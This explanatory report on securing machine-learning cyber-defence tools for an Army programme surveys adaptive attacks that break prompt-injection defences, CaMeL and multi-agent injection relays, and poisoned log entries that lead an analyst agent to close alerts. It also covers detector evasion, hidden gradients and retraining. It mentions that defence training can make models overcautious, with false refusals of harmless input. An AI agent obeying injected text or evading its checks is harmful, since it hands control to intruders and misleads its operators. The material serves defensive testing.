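All the attacks in that table were written in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection or against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The defences included protective instructions, trained models, filters and hidden checks. To look for attacks, the researchers used automatic search, reinforcement learning and gradients, and ran a contest with more than 500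 human participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for the majority. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, attack success rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The adaptive search also beat three of the four separate filters that look for injections more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

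These attackers had advantages that an intruder might lack. They could retry many times, and against the filters they saw a confidence score after each attempt. The intruder who writes in the file server's log may learn only whether the laptop stays connected. However, an intruder needs to succeed only once, and if the Army built an agent on a freely available model, the intruder could practise on a copy and use the live network only for the finished attack.

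Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. In their white-box test, which did not involve agent tasks, a gradient attack succeeded 47% of the time with the defence and 98% without it.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the trained models' failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They argue that adversarial training has given meaningful protection only when developers search for new attacks inside the training loop, and even then only against the kinds of attack they searched for. The malware experiments with random and aimed alterations led to a similar conclusion.

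*SecPO* (2026), by some of the researchers behind Meta-SecAlign, adds this kind of search. For each training example, a second language model generates several injections. The model being trained responds to each, a judge model scores how far each response obeyed the injection, and the most successful injection is used in the training step. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, which an army can afford. The trained model may still fail against attackers more inventive than the model that generates the injections, since people beat automatic search in the 2025 study.

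Harder tests have also exposed weaknesses, even when the attacks were not adapted to the defence. On *AgentDyn* (2026), which has more varied tasks, attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and it completed only 53.4% of its tasks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injections that stay dormant until a later user message triggers them. Meta-SecAlign blocked every attack meant to work immediately, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded. By then the injected instruction was part of the conversation history, and the message that triggered it was harmless and came from a trusted user.

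Delayed injections are a risk for an agent that keeps one conversation open through a whole watch. The agent might ignore an instruction injected into the log at 02:00, then act on it at 06:00 when the next officer asks for a list of open alerts. Starting a new conversation for each alert would reduce this risk, but the agent would miss connections between alerts.

Training can also make a model overcautious. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this kind of training to false refusals and worse performance on harmless inputs, which it attributes to models learning shortcuts. Security logs are full of genuine commands, so an analyst agent that ignores anything resembling an instruction would miss evidence.

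### Fixing the agent's actions in program code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a hybrid design that assumes an injection will sometimes fool the model. Ordinary program code then limits what the fooled model can affect. It works in four steps:

1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
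2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined language model reads the text and returns a value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against written policies.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection reaching the quarantined model can change only the value that model returns, and can't send instructions back to the privileged model.

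Suppose an officer asks the agent to review the file server's alerts, isolate hostile machines and close false alarms. The privileged model writes a program that fetches each alert, has the quarantined model label it "hostile" or "harmless", and then isolates the machine or closes the alert. The poisoned entry reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no step that adds a machine to the trusted list, so that part of the attack fails however the sentence is worded. But the quarantined model may still label the alert "harmless", and the program will then close it.

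Training and CaMeL therefore protect against different parts of this attack. Training makes the sentence less likely to change the verdict, but if it fails, the agent can take any action its tools allow. CaMeL restricts the agent's actions, but the sentence can still change the verdict. A builder could use both by putting a model like Meta-SecAlign in the quarantined role. Chen and colleagues also regard the two approaches as complementary.

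### False data instead of instructions

An attacker can mislead an agent with false information, without giving it any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested several defences against this kind of attack, including three versions of CaMeL. The version with ordinary policies failed 23.1% of the time. A strict version stopped every attack, while all the other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0%.

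The strict version also tracks implicit flows, in which untrusted data affects an action without appearing in it. In the example, the program might contain the step "if the verdict is harmless, close alert 17". The number 17 comes from the trusted alert system, so checking the number alone would reveal no problem. But the decision to close the alert depends on a verdict drawn from text the attacker could write. Strict tracking marks the whole step as untrusted, and a policy can then stop it or refer it to a person.

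This is safe but awkward for cyber defence, because almost every decision depends on data that an intruder can influence. Policies could treat actions differently, for example by letting the agent isolate a laptop on untrusted evidence but requiring a person to close an alert. An intruder could still exploit that rule by planting evidence that gets healthy machines isolated. Keeping the language model out of decisions that simple code can make helps more. A program can count 60 failed log-ins in an hour and isolate the laptop without reading the user names. To evade it, the intruder would have to guess passwords more slowly, which is a greater burden than adding a sentence to the log to mislead a language model.

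### Tasks that CaMeL leaves undone

Published measurements show that CaMeL is secure on standard tests, but they differ on how well the agent still performs its tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. The paper's own system completed 59.

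SecureClaw competes with CaMeL, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. Still, *AutoDojo* (2026) reached a similar result. Across five models, it found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five. It also adapted its attacks to each defence, and these regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped the standard attacks. Rewording an injection does not help against CaMeL if CaMeL's policies are correct, because its protection doesn't depend on recognising the wording.

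CaMeL probably fails some tasks because its privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. Planning this way works for a request such as "send these notes to Julie". An intrusion investigation is harder to plan, since an analyst finds a strange process, looks up what started it, and chooses the next step based on the answer. A program written in advance has to anticipate the possible answers at each step. SecureClaw keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool at a time, which may explain much of its advantage over CaMeL. An army might therefore use CaMeL for routine responses and leave open-ended investigation to agents that can read data but not change anything.

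The program itself can also be a weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance how information will move through a plan.

### Passing text from one agent to another

The Army is planning a team of agents, and protecting each agent separately doesn't necessarily protect the team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and a coordinator gave them tasks. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers had hidden an instruction in the database.

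No agent broke its own rules in this attack. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the hidden text as data and followed their original programs. The coordinator then included the summary, with the hidden instruction still in it, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user, so its privileged model read the instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

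In the Army's case, an agent that reads logs might pass a summary to an agent that blocks traffic. The second agent would then receive the poisoned user name as part of an instruction from the first. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions.

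On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the worked attack is stronger evidence of the flaw than the benchmark. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest of the five models tested. The researchers, who included one of CaMeL's designers, switched off its data policies to study the control of actions alone.

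### What Project Griffin's controls can catch

DefenseScoop reports that the Griffin solicitation requires administrators to be able to set the confidence an agent needs before it may take a given level of action. They must also have a kill switch that stops pending high-level actions within seconds, a way to undo commands, and a complete record of every action.

These controls work best when an agent does too much, and help less when it wrongly does nothing. If an injection makes the agent block a healthy server, someone will notice the outage and can reverse the command. But closing the alert on the laptop disrupts nobody, and the kill switch has no pending action to stop. Reopening the alert later won't recover documents the intruder has already copied. A confidence threshold doesn't help much either, because the sentence in the log may also raise the model's confidence that the laptop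 is harmless.

Human checks have a similar weakness if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, because the injection can distort that too. Reviewers need to see the original log entry next to the summary, and ideally they would check a sample of closed alerts as well as the proposed actions. Reviewing every closed alert would be safest, but the Army wants Griffin because people can't keep up with the alerts.

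### Responders that learn by trial and reward

An automated responder can be a smaller neural network instead of a language model. Reinforcement learning can train it to choose among fixed actions, such as inspecting a machine, removing malware or restoring a clean copy. At each step the responder receives a description of the computer network, picks an action and gets a reward. It typically loses points for every machine the attacker controls and every service it interrupts. Prompt injection doesn't work on such a responder because it doesn't read text as instructions, but an attacker can still try to mislead it through the measurements it receives.

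Researchers use simulators because an untrained responder cannot safely learn by trial and error on a working military network. The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which entrants submit agents to defend a simulated network against simulated attackers. They give researchers a common test, but a high score shows only that an agent can defend that network against those attackers.

A responder trained against one attacker can easily learn to counter only that attacker's habits. Suppose one simulated attacker goes straight for the main server and another explores the network machine by machine. A responder trained only on the direct attacker loses 5 points against it but 40 against the explorer. A responder trained on both loses 12 points against the direct attacker and 15 against the explorer. The first responder looks better in a test against the direct attacker, but it would do much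 worse if a real intruder chose to explore.

Developers can instead train the attacker too. The aim is then

max over π of min over a of E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T ]

where π is the responder's policy, a is the attacker's, r_t is the responder's reward at step t, and E is the average over many simulated intrusions. This is the objective from malware training again, with a whole campaign in place of an altered file. Developers approximate it by training each side in turn. If the responder faces only the latest attacker, it may forget how to stop earlier ones, so it helps to keep a pool of old attackers in the training. The responder also learns only about moves that the simulator allows. If the simulated attacker can't steal a password from an administrator, training will not prepare the responder for one who does.

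### Behaviour trees with learned parts

A behaviour tree is a human-readable set of checks and actions in a fixed order. It offers a hybrid alternative to a single neural network that makes every decision. Potteiger and colleagues used behaviour trees with learned parts for cyber defence and tested them in simulation.

For the laptop, a tree might first check whether the machine is on a list of critical systems and, if it is, call a person. Otherwise, if a learned detector gives the machine a high score, a learned policy chooses between removing the malware and restoring the whole machine. If the score is low, the tree keeps monitoring. The learned policy can pick the wrong remedy, but it can't shut down an air-defence computer on the list, because the tree only calls a person for those machines.

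As with CaMeL, written code limits the actions while a learned part supplies some of the judgements, and the weakness is the same. An attacker who lowers the detector's score keeps the tree on the monitoring branch and can continue the intrusion while the tree follows its rules correctly. The tree does make the failure easier to trace, because its record shows which check sent it down that branch.

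### Disturbing a detector trained by reinforcement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, show how badly an attack can distort the scores of an intrusion detector. They attacked a detector trained by reinforcement learning on CICIDS2018, a public dataset. For each connection, the detector scores the answers "harmless" and "malicious" by estimating the reward for each, then gives the answer with the higher score.

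Most attacks in the earlier sections compute a separate change for each input. This one computes a single change u, no larger than ε, and adds it to every record. The researchers let u alter only features they judged an attacker could control, and recalculated the features that depend on those. All features ranged from 0 to 1, so a limit of ε = 0.09 would allow, for example, nine features to move by 3% of their range each.

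At ε = 0.04, the detector missed about 20% of malicious connections. At ε = 0.09, it missed 72%, but its accuracy was still 73% because most of the test records were harmless. A second version of the attack concentrated the change on the most influential features and did more damage at most values of ε.

This was a white-box attack on records rather than live traffic, so the miss rates may overstate what an intruder could achieve. But a universal change removes one practical obstacle, because an attacker can compute it before the intrusion and apply it to every connection. Zhang and colleagues also report that the attack transferred well to other models. They did not set out to test defences, so it remains unclear how far adversarial training would restore detection.

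The detector also had an easier job than a responder. It labelled each connection once, and its answer didn't affect what came next. A responder's mistakes change the network it has to defend, so missing one compromised machine may lead to several more. But a responder may also get another chance to notice the intruder. The detector's miss rate for single connections therefore can't be used to calculate how often a responder would lose a network.

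Moving a responder from a simulator to a real network raises further problems. Restoring a machine may take one step and always work in the simulator, but on a real network it can take hours and destroy a unit's unsaved work. Real users also do odd things that no simulator includes, and the responder may treat these as attacks. A military unit could first run the responder alongside its human operators, letting it propose actions without carrying them out. This trial would reveal many of the false alarms, but probably little about how the responder handles capable intruders, since few are likely to appear during it.

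## Testing whether the defence works

The malware detector PAD-SMA and the language model Meta-SecAlign both looked secure until researchers tried stronger attacks, because the original tests were too easy. A military buyer needs harder tests before the system goes into service.

### Six steps in order

Testers should write down the threat model and freeze the detector before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to leave out a successful attack as unrealistic. They should freeze the exact version that will go into service, including its preprocessing and alarm threshold. Developers often shrink a model for a small device by storing its numbers less precisely. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards agency NIST, that the lost precision can make a model easier to attack. Results for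 a full-size model on the mail gateway may therefore not hold for a compressed copy on a laptop.

Testers should next measure how many unaltered threats the detector catches at a false positive rate the unit can handle. If the gateway receives 50,000 harmless attachments a day and its analysts can check 50 false alarms a day, the false positive rate can't exceed 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low takes many harmless files. At that rate, a test on 1,000 files would produce one false alarm on average, and could easily produce none or three. A test on 100,000 would produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. Testers should also set the threshold on one collection of files and measure on another, because a threshold tuned to the test files will make the detector look better than it is.

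Testers then run known attacks, including standard ones from public software and simple tricks such as repacking. These tests take little effort, and if a detector fails them, testers can return it to its developer without further testing. Passing them proves little, because the developer has probably trained the detector on the same attacks. In every attack test, testers count an altered file only if it still works.

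In the fourth step, a separate team designs an adaptive attack using all the knowledge the threat model gives the attacker. If the gateway combines a filter, a detector and two rules, the team looks for alterations that get past all four. It keeps adding search steps or queries until the attack's success rate stops rising. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. This suggests that the 10,000 messages allowed in the gateway's threat model could be more than enough, although the figure doesn't come from mail gateways.

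If none of 100 attacked files gets past the defence, the attack's true success rate could still be 3%, because an attack that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

The fifth step is to run kinds of attack that the developer kept out of training, then combine the results of all the attacks file by file. Suppose three attacks each get 20% of the files through, so the average is 20%. An attacker who tries all three will get 20% of the files through if the attacks succeed on the same files, but 60% if they succeed on different ones. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths each against 16 models. In that benchmark, worst-case performance was below random guessing, even where average performance had improved.

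Finally, testers report the computing time needed for training, the delay for each file, the memory used on a laptop and any loss of ordinary detection. The attacker's effort matters too. If disguising a file used to take a second of computing and now takes a week, the defence may be worth having even though the attack still eventually succeeds.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

An attack that follows gradients can fail against a weak detector if something in the detector makes the gradients useless, such as a filter that rounds features to the nearest multiple of 16. Suppose a file has a feature value of 100. The filter rounds it to 96, and the detector multiplies that by 0.005 to get a score of 0.48, which is above its threshold of 0.45, so it flags the file. Changing the feature to 99 or 101 leaves the score at 0.48, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.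 But lowering the feature to 87 changes the rounded value to 80 and the score to 0.40, and the detector no longer flags the file.

A tester can find this weakness by leaving the rounding out when calculating the gradient and keeping it in when scoring the file. The gradient is then 0.005, which correctly shows that lowering the feature lowers the score. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the general form of this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The general form replaces any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating the gradient.

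They dealt with two other causes of useless gradients. A defence that changes its input at random gives a different gradient on each run, so they averaged the gradient over many runs. A defence that processes its input repeatedly can make the gradient vanishingly small or enormous, so they rewrote the attack in terms of other variables to keep the repeated processing out of the gradient calculation.

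Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading models that often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The limited precision of computer arithmetic then produced gradients of zero. Standard attacks stalled, and the models looked more robust than they were until the researchers changed the attack's loss function.

Decision trees, such as those in the last stage of ODXU, have no useful gradients, so testers have to attack them with queries or with adversarial examples made for another model.

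Hiding gradients has some value if the attacker lacks the hidden information, such as Google's secret key for Gmail's file-type router. If testers assume the attacker has captured a laptop, they must also give the attacker the key.

### What happened to the image defences

Athalye and colleagues tried their techniques on nine image defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the seventh. Only the two that used adversarial training did not rely on hidden gradients, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy. The datasets and the permitted changes to the images varied, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences.

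The researchers listed five warning signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack found nothing.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

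PAD-SMA showed the third sign before anyone broke it, because even attacks with no limit on their changes usually failed. But this check needs care with real malware. Since the altered program still has to work, even an unlimited attacker may never reach 100% success.

Developers responded to such findings by adding adaptive attacks to their own tests, but these attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that such tests cannot be automated. A buyer should therefore be wary of a vendor who presents an automatic tool's output as an adaptive evaluation.

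The five warning signs can't replace an adaptive attack either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) re-examined a defence that adds random noise inside a neural network and had shown none of the five signs. They tested it on an adversarially trained image model, using 100 categories of picture. Under a ten-step attack, the model's accuracy was 51% without the noise and 61% with it. When the researchers averaged the gradient over 25 runs, accuracy with the noise fell to 45%, so the noise had made the model weaker. They recommend always including such averaging in tests of random defences, and add that even this may not expose every case.

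*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how comparing attacks can separate real robustness from apparent robustness. It tested defences that compress and rebuild a picture before a model classifies it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks, which is the second sign on the list. Another, CRDR, stayed strong against all the attacks. The attack that used CRDR's true gradients was usually the most effective or nearly so, as expected when a defence doesn't hide its gradients. An attack that used approximate gradients sometimes did better at the largest changes to the picture, so even CRDR may hide its gradients a little at that level.

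Researchers who defend language-model agents have been slower to adopt adaptive testing. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) found that most tests of agent defences still used fixed attacks. The 2025 study that broke 12 such defences shows how misleading these tests can be. *Auto-ART* reports that there is still no single procedure for finding hidden gradients across ordinary models, randomised models, models that combine text and images, and agents.

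### What NIST says about the limits

NIST's 2025 taxonomy takes account of this history. It doesn't set requirements or say how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly tested defences against weak attacks, only for stronger ones to break them. They name three approaches to evasion that have proved resilient:

- Adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy and takes a lot of computing.
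- Randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers on noisy copies of an input. It also lowers accuracy, and it typically certifies only some of the inputs.
- Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's answers. It is expensive and doesn't scale well to large networks.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that adversarial training doesn't carry over from one threat model to another, and that the guarantees from smoothing are typically too narrow to cover all changes that are too small to see. It finds no defence that combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness well enough.

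Some defences detect altered inputs and reject them instead of trying to classify them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detection is as hard as correct classification, so a vendor's tamper detector should undergo the same adaptive tests as any other defence.

The taxonomy also explains that published results are hard to compare because there are few reliable benchmarks and research groups make different assumptions about the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues want developers to try to break their own defences, including with attacks they hadn't foreseen. They concede that this is slow and difficult, so many developers do it badly.

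They also recommend measuring accuracy, robustness and other qualities together. For example, the malware detector trained with GreedyBlock did better than the one trained on all three older attacks, both on unaltered malware and under attack. If a third detector resisted attacks better than the GreedyBlock detector but caught less unaltered malware, the buyer would have to decide which weakness matters more.

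Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing worthwhile, because it can close off many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers. But testing can't prove that no attack exists. They suggest that organisations trusting a model with high-stakes decisions may need measures beyond testing. On a military network, that could mean keeping a second detector that uses different evidence, or not letting the model act alone.

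### A published claim about military cyber tools

*Ethical and Adversarial Risks of Generative AI in Military Cyber Tools* (Varadarajan, 2025) reports large gains from the methods covered here. Varadarajan lists affiliations with the US Army and the University of Denver. The paper compares "traditional" defences with "AI-enhanced" ones, which use generated attacks, adversarial training and reinforcement learning.

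| Measure | Traditional | AI-enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Phishing email detection rate | 78% | 93% |
| Network intrusion detection | 85% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 12% | 5% |
| Response time | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The paper doesn't name a dataset or give the number of files, messages or connections in the tests. It mentions two standard gradient attacks as ways to produce training examples, but doesn't specify their strength or whether the tests included them. It also doesn't identify the products or models in the traditional baseline.

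The missing baseline is a serious problem. Varadarajan describes traditional detection as relying on signatures and rules of thumb. If that was the baseline, some or all of the gain could have come from switching to a learned detector rather than from adversarial training. Measuring what adversarial training added would require testing the same learned detector with and without it.

Varadarajan credits generative models with better malware and phishing detection, adversarial training with fewer false alarms, and reinforcement learning with fewer missed attacks. The table compares only two complete systems, so it can't separate these effects. Crediting adversarial training with fewer false alarms is also odd, because in most of the experiments on malware detectors it made the detectors worse at telling harmless files from harmful ones.

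The figures for the traditional systems are also inconsistent. The paper defines detection accuracy as the true positive rate, which means these systems missed 20% of malware, 22% of phishing and 15% of intrusions. No average of those rates can equal the reported 12% false negative rate. If "accuracy" instead means the share of all answers that are right, the 12% false negative rate and 10% false positive rate imply an accuracy between 88% and 90%, which is higher than all three detection figures. The error rates may come from a different test, but the paper doesn't describe one.

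Varadarajan calls the fall in missed attacks from 12% to 5% statistically significant, but nobody can check this without the sample size. By the usual test, the difference would not be significant if each system faced 100 attacks (12 misses against 5), but it easily would be if each faced 1,000 (120 against 50).

The most important omission is a result for attacked inputs. The paper defines a robustness measure, the percentage of adversarial attacks that the system identifies correctly, but gives no value for it. It also does not describe any of the six measures in the table as a result on inputs altered to fool the detector. The paper therefore gives no number to support its claim that its experiments showed adversarial training making models more robust.

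The conclusions that don't depend on the table still hold. It is reasonable to train on simulated attacks, to report false positives and false negatives separately, and to have a person approve serious actions. Varadarajan is also clearly right that the systems need much more validation before military use. But the claims about the size of the gains and which method caused them can't be relied on. The civilian malware experiments are better evidence that adversarial training can help, because their data and attacks are identified.

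### How many of the alarms would be real

Even if every figure in that table were correct, the enhanced system would be hard to use on a busy network. If a share p of events is malicious, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose 100 events in a million are malicious. The table applies this formula to Varadarajan's two systems and to two stricter false positive rates.

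| True positive rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 80 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 95% | 4% | 95 | about 40,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

The enhanced system would catch 15 more attacks and raise about 60,000 fewer false alarms. But an analyst who spent one minute on each of its alarms would still need about 670 hours to review them all. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add only five real alarms to the 40,000 false ones, so at this level of performance a buyer should care much more about the false positive rate.

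The calculation treats every event separately, which makes detection look somewhat harder than it is. One intrusion usually causes many events, and a detector may expose the intruder by catching a few of them. Software can also group alarms that concern the same machine. An acceptance test should therefore count both events and intrusions, and shouldn't report a rate for one as if it applied to the other.

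### What 90% could mean for Panoptic Junction

Brandon Pugh's figure of roughly 90% for Panoptic Junction, the Army's monitoring platform, leaves the same questions open. The Vanguard USA reports it without a test set, baseline or definition of success. On a network with 100 malicious events in a million, it could mean at least three things:

- If it is the true positive rate, the platform catches 90 of the 100 malicious events, with an unknown number of false alarms.
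- If it is the share of all events that the platform labels correctly, it gets 100,000 wrong, and those could include all 100 malicious ones.
- If it is the share of alarms that are real, analysts would waste little time, but the platform might raise only ten alarms and miss 91 attacks.

The true positive rate is the most natural reading, because Pugh was talking about detecting malicious activity. But the Army can't know this rate on a live network unless it knows about the attacks the platform missed. It could plant test attacks and count how many the platform finds, or use past intrusions that investigators discovered by other means. Planted attacks may be easier to detect than real ones, and the known past intrusions exclude any that nobody discovered. The public account also leaves out whether any attacker in the test knew about Panoptic Junction and tried to evade it.

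Outsiders can't use the figure to judge the platform without the details, although none of this suggests that the figure is false, and the Army may have good reasons to keep the details secret. The Army itself needs them before Project Griffin's agents begin acting on alerts, because a false alarm that now wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time could then disconnect a healthy machine.

According to The Vanguard USA, Pugh said that the Army plans to ask industry for automated purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together to test a network's defences. He gave no date. Automation would let the Army repeat known attacks after every change to the network, but if Tramèr and colleagues are right, the Army will still need people to design adaptive attacks.

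### West Point's assessment tool

According to ExecutiveBiz, the Robotics Research Center at the US Military Academy and Concurrent Technologies Corp., a Pennsylvania company, are developing a tool that tests a different weakness, how easily someone can steal a model. The company announced the project, called the AI Security Assessment Tool, in 2026. In a typical model-stealing attack, someone sends many inputs to a model, records its answers and trains a copy on them. The attacker can then use the copy to practise evading the original.

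The tool is meant to show which model designs and training methods leak the most private information. It will also test how well adversarial training, differential privacy and other protections hold up against theft. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect a model. Other planned tests cover how well privacy methods hide the characteristics of the training data and which parts of a model an attacker is most likely to target. The developers built the tool from code the company had written for earlier projects, so that researchers can rearrange it for new experiments.

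This could be useful for a military intrusion detector, whose training data might reveal what the defenders know about past intruders. But a detector that is hard to copy may still miss a repacked file, and adversarial training against evasion may leave a detector easy to copy. Resistance to copying also matters less if the enemy can capture a laptop with the model on it.

Testers would learn more about evasion from the tool if they took the attack one step further. They could count the queries needed to build a good copy of the mail gateway's model, design altered files to evade the copy, and measure how many also get past the original. The partners have not published any results, so it isn't yet clear how well the tool works or whether it will include such a test.

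### What an acceptance report must contain

- The threat model, dated before the tests, and the exact version of the system tested, with its preprocessing and alarm threshold.
- The source, dates and size of the test data, and how much of it came from a military network.
- The true positive rate at a false positive rate that the unit's analysts can handle, with the expected number of real and false alarms per day.
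- The same measurements for the same detector without the defence.
- The success rate of each attack, the number of attempts, proof that the altered inputs still worked, and the share of inputs that at least one attack got through.
- Who designed the adaptive attack, what they knew, how long they had, whether their success rate had stopped rising, and what the checks for hidden gradients found.
- Results for at least one kind of attack that the developer did not use in training.
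- The cost in computing, delay, memory and lost detection of unaltered threats, and what each successful attack cost the attacker.
- The failures that remain, and the name of the officer who accepts the risk.

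## Retraining without losing the defence

An acceptance test measures a detector's accuracy when it enters service, but that accuracy usually falls afterwards because threats and normal activity change while the model stays the same. Researchers call this concept drift. Malware authors write new programs and rework old ones. A headquarters might install new video-conferencing software, and an intrusion detector trained before the change could flag every call. Developers therefore have to retrain the detector, but retraining can undo some of its resistance to attack, and it can let in data that an enemy has tampered with.

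### How fast detectors become outdated

Many published accuracy figures hide this decline because the researchers mixed old and new samples before dividing them into training and test sets. The detector then learns from malware newer than some of the malware in the test, which no detector in service can do. *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of Android malware detectors, proposed rules to prevent this and similar errors, and a way to score a detector over a period instead of at one moment. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

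*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) followed these rules with 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Seven detectors averaged an F1 score of 80% in the first month of testing, but only 27% over three years without retraining.

Windows malware also changes quickly. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, collected samples from March to December 2024 and sorted them into families of related programs. In each month, 27% to 50% of the families had not appeared in the previous month sampled. None of these samples came from a military network, where the rate of change could be quite different.

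Detectors also become easier to fool as they age. McFadden and colleagues built an attack that learns by trial and reward how to disguise a malicious app with pieces of code from harmless ones. It uses only the detector's verdict and is limited to 20 tries per app. Its success rate was 70% on malware from the same year as the detector's training data, 79% on malware from one year later, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later. The detectors had caught all of these apps before the attack altered them, so this loss adds to the ordinary decline in detection.

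Developers can retrain on a fixed schedule or when they detect signs of drift, meaning a change in the incoming files. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares two learned methods of detecting drift with a standard statistical measure of how far two sets of data differ. One method groups similar samples, and the other learns the boundary of the old data. A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but an analyst still has to find out whether the cause is new malware, new office software or someone deliberately feeding the system unusual files.

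### What ordinary retraining does to a hardened detector

McFadden and colleagues measured drift and robustness together. Each month, they retrained each detector on 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector was least certain about them. The table shows the averages for several ways of maintaining a detector.

| Maintenance | F1 over three years | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
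|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start only | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then ordinary monthly retraining | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly retraining that includes newly attacked apps | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining brought a hardened detector almost up to date, but attacks on it then succeeded about a fifth of the time, probably because the new malware entered the training set only in unaltered form. For the last row, the researchers attacked each month's new malware before retraining and added the altered versions to the update. This kept nearly all of the protection.

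The attack success rates in the table are probably too low, because the attacker learned its methods at the start and never adapted to the hardened detectors. In a separate test, the researchers trained new attackers against detectors that had only the initial adversarial training. Those attackers succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the attacker that never adapted. An average F1 score of 49% is also poor, so even the best method would need other defences alongside it.

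A detector can lose its protection even when the underlying malware hasn't changed. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors against attacks that used only half the available code fragments. An attacker limited to the same fragments succeeded 9% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91%. Retraining therefore has to include new disguises as well as new malware, and someone has to keep looking for those disguises.

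### Does hardening get in the way of detecting new malware?

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a policy report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that hardening a model against attack makes it miss more ordinary malware. A model uses any pattern that improves its predictions, including patterns an attacker can fake. Hardening stops the model from relying on those patterns, but they also helped it recognise ordinary malware. Because malware and attacks on the model both keep changing, defenders have to keep adjusting the balance between resisting attacks and detecting malware.

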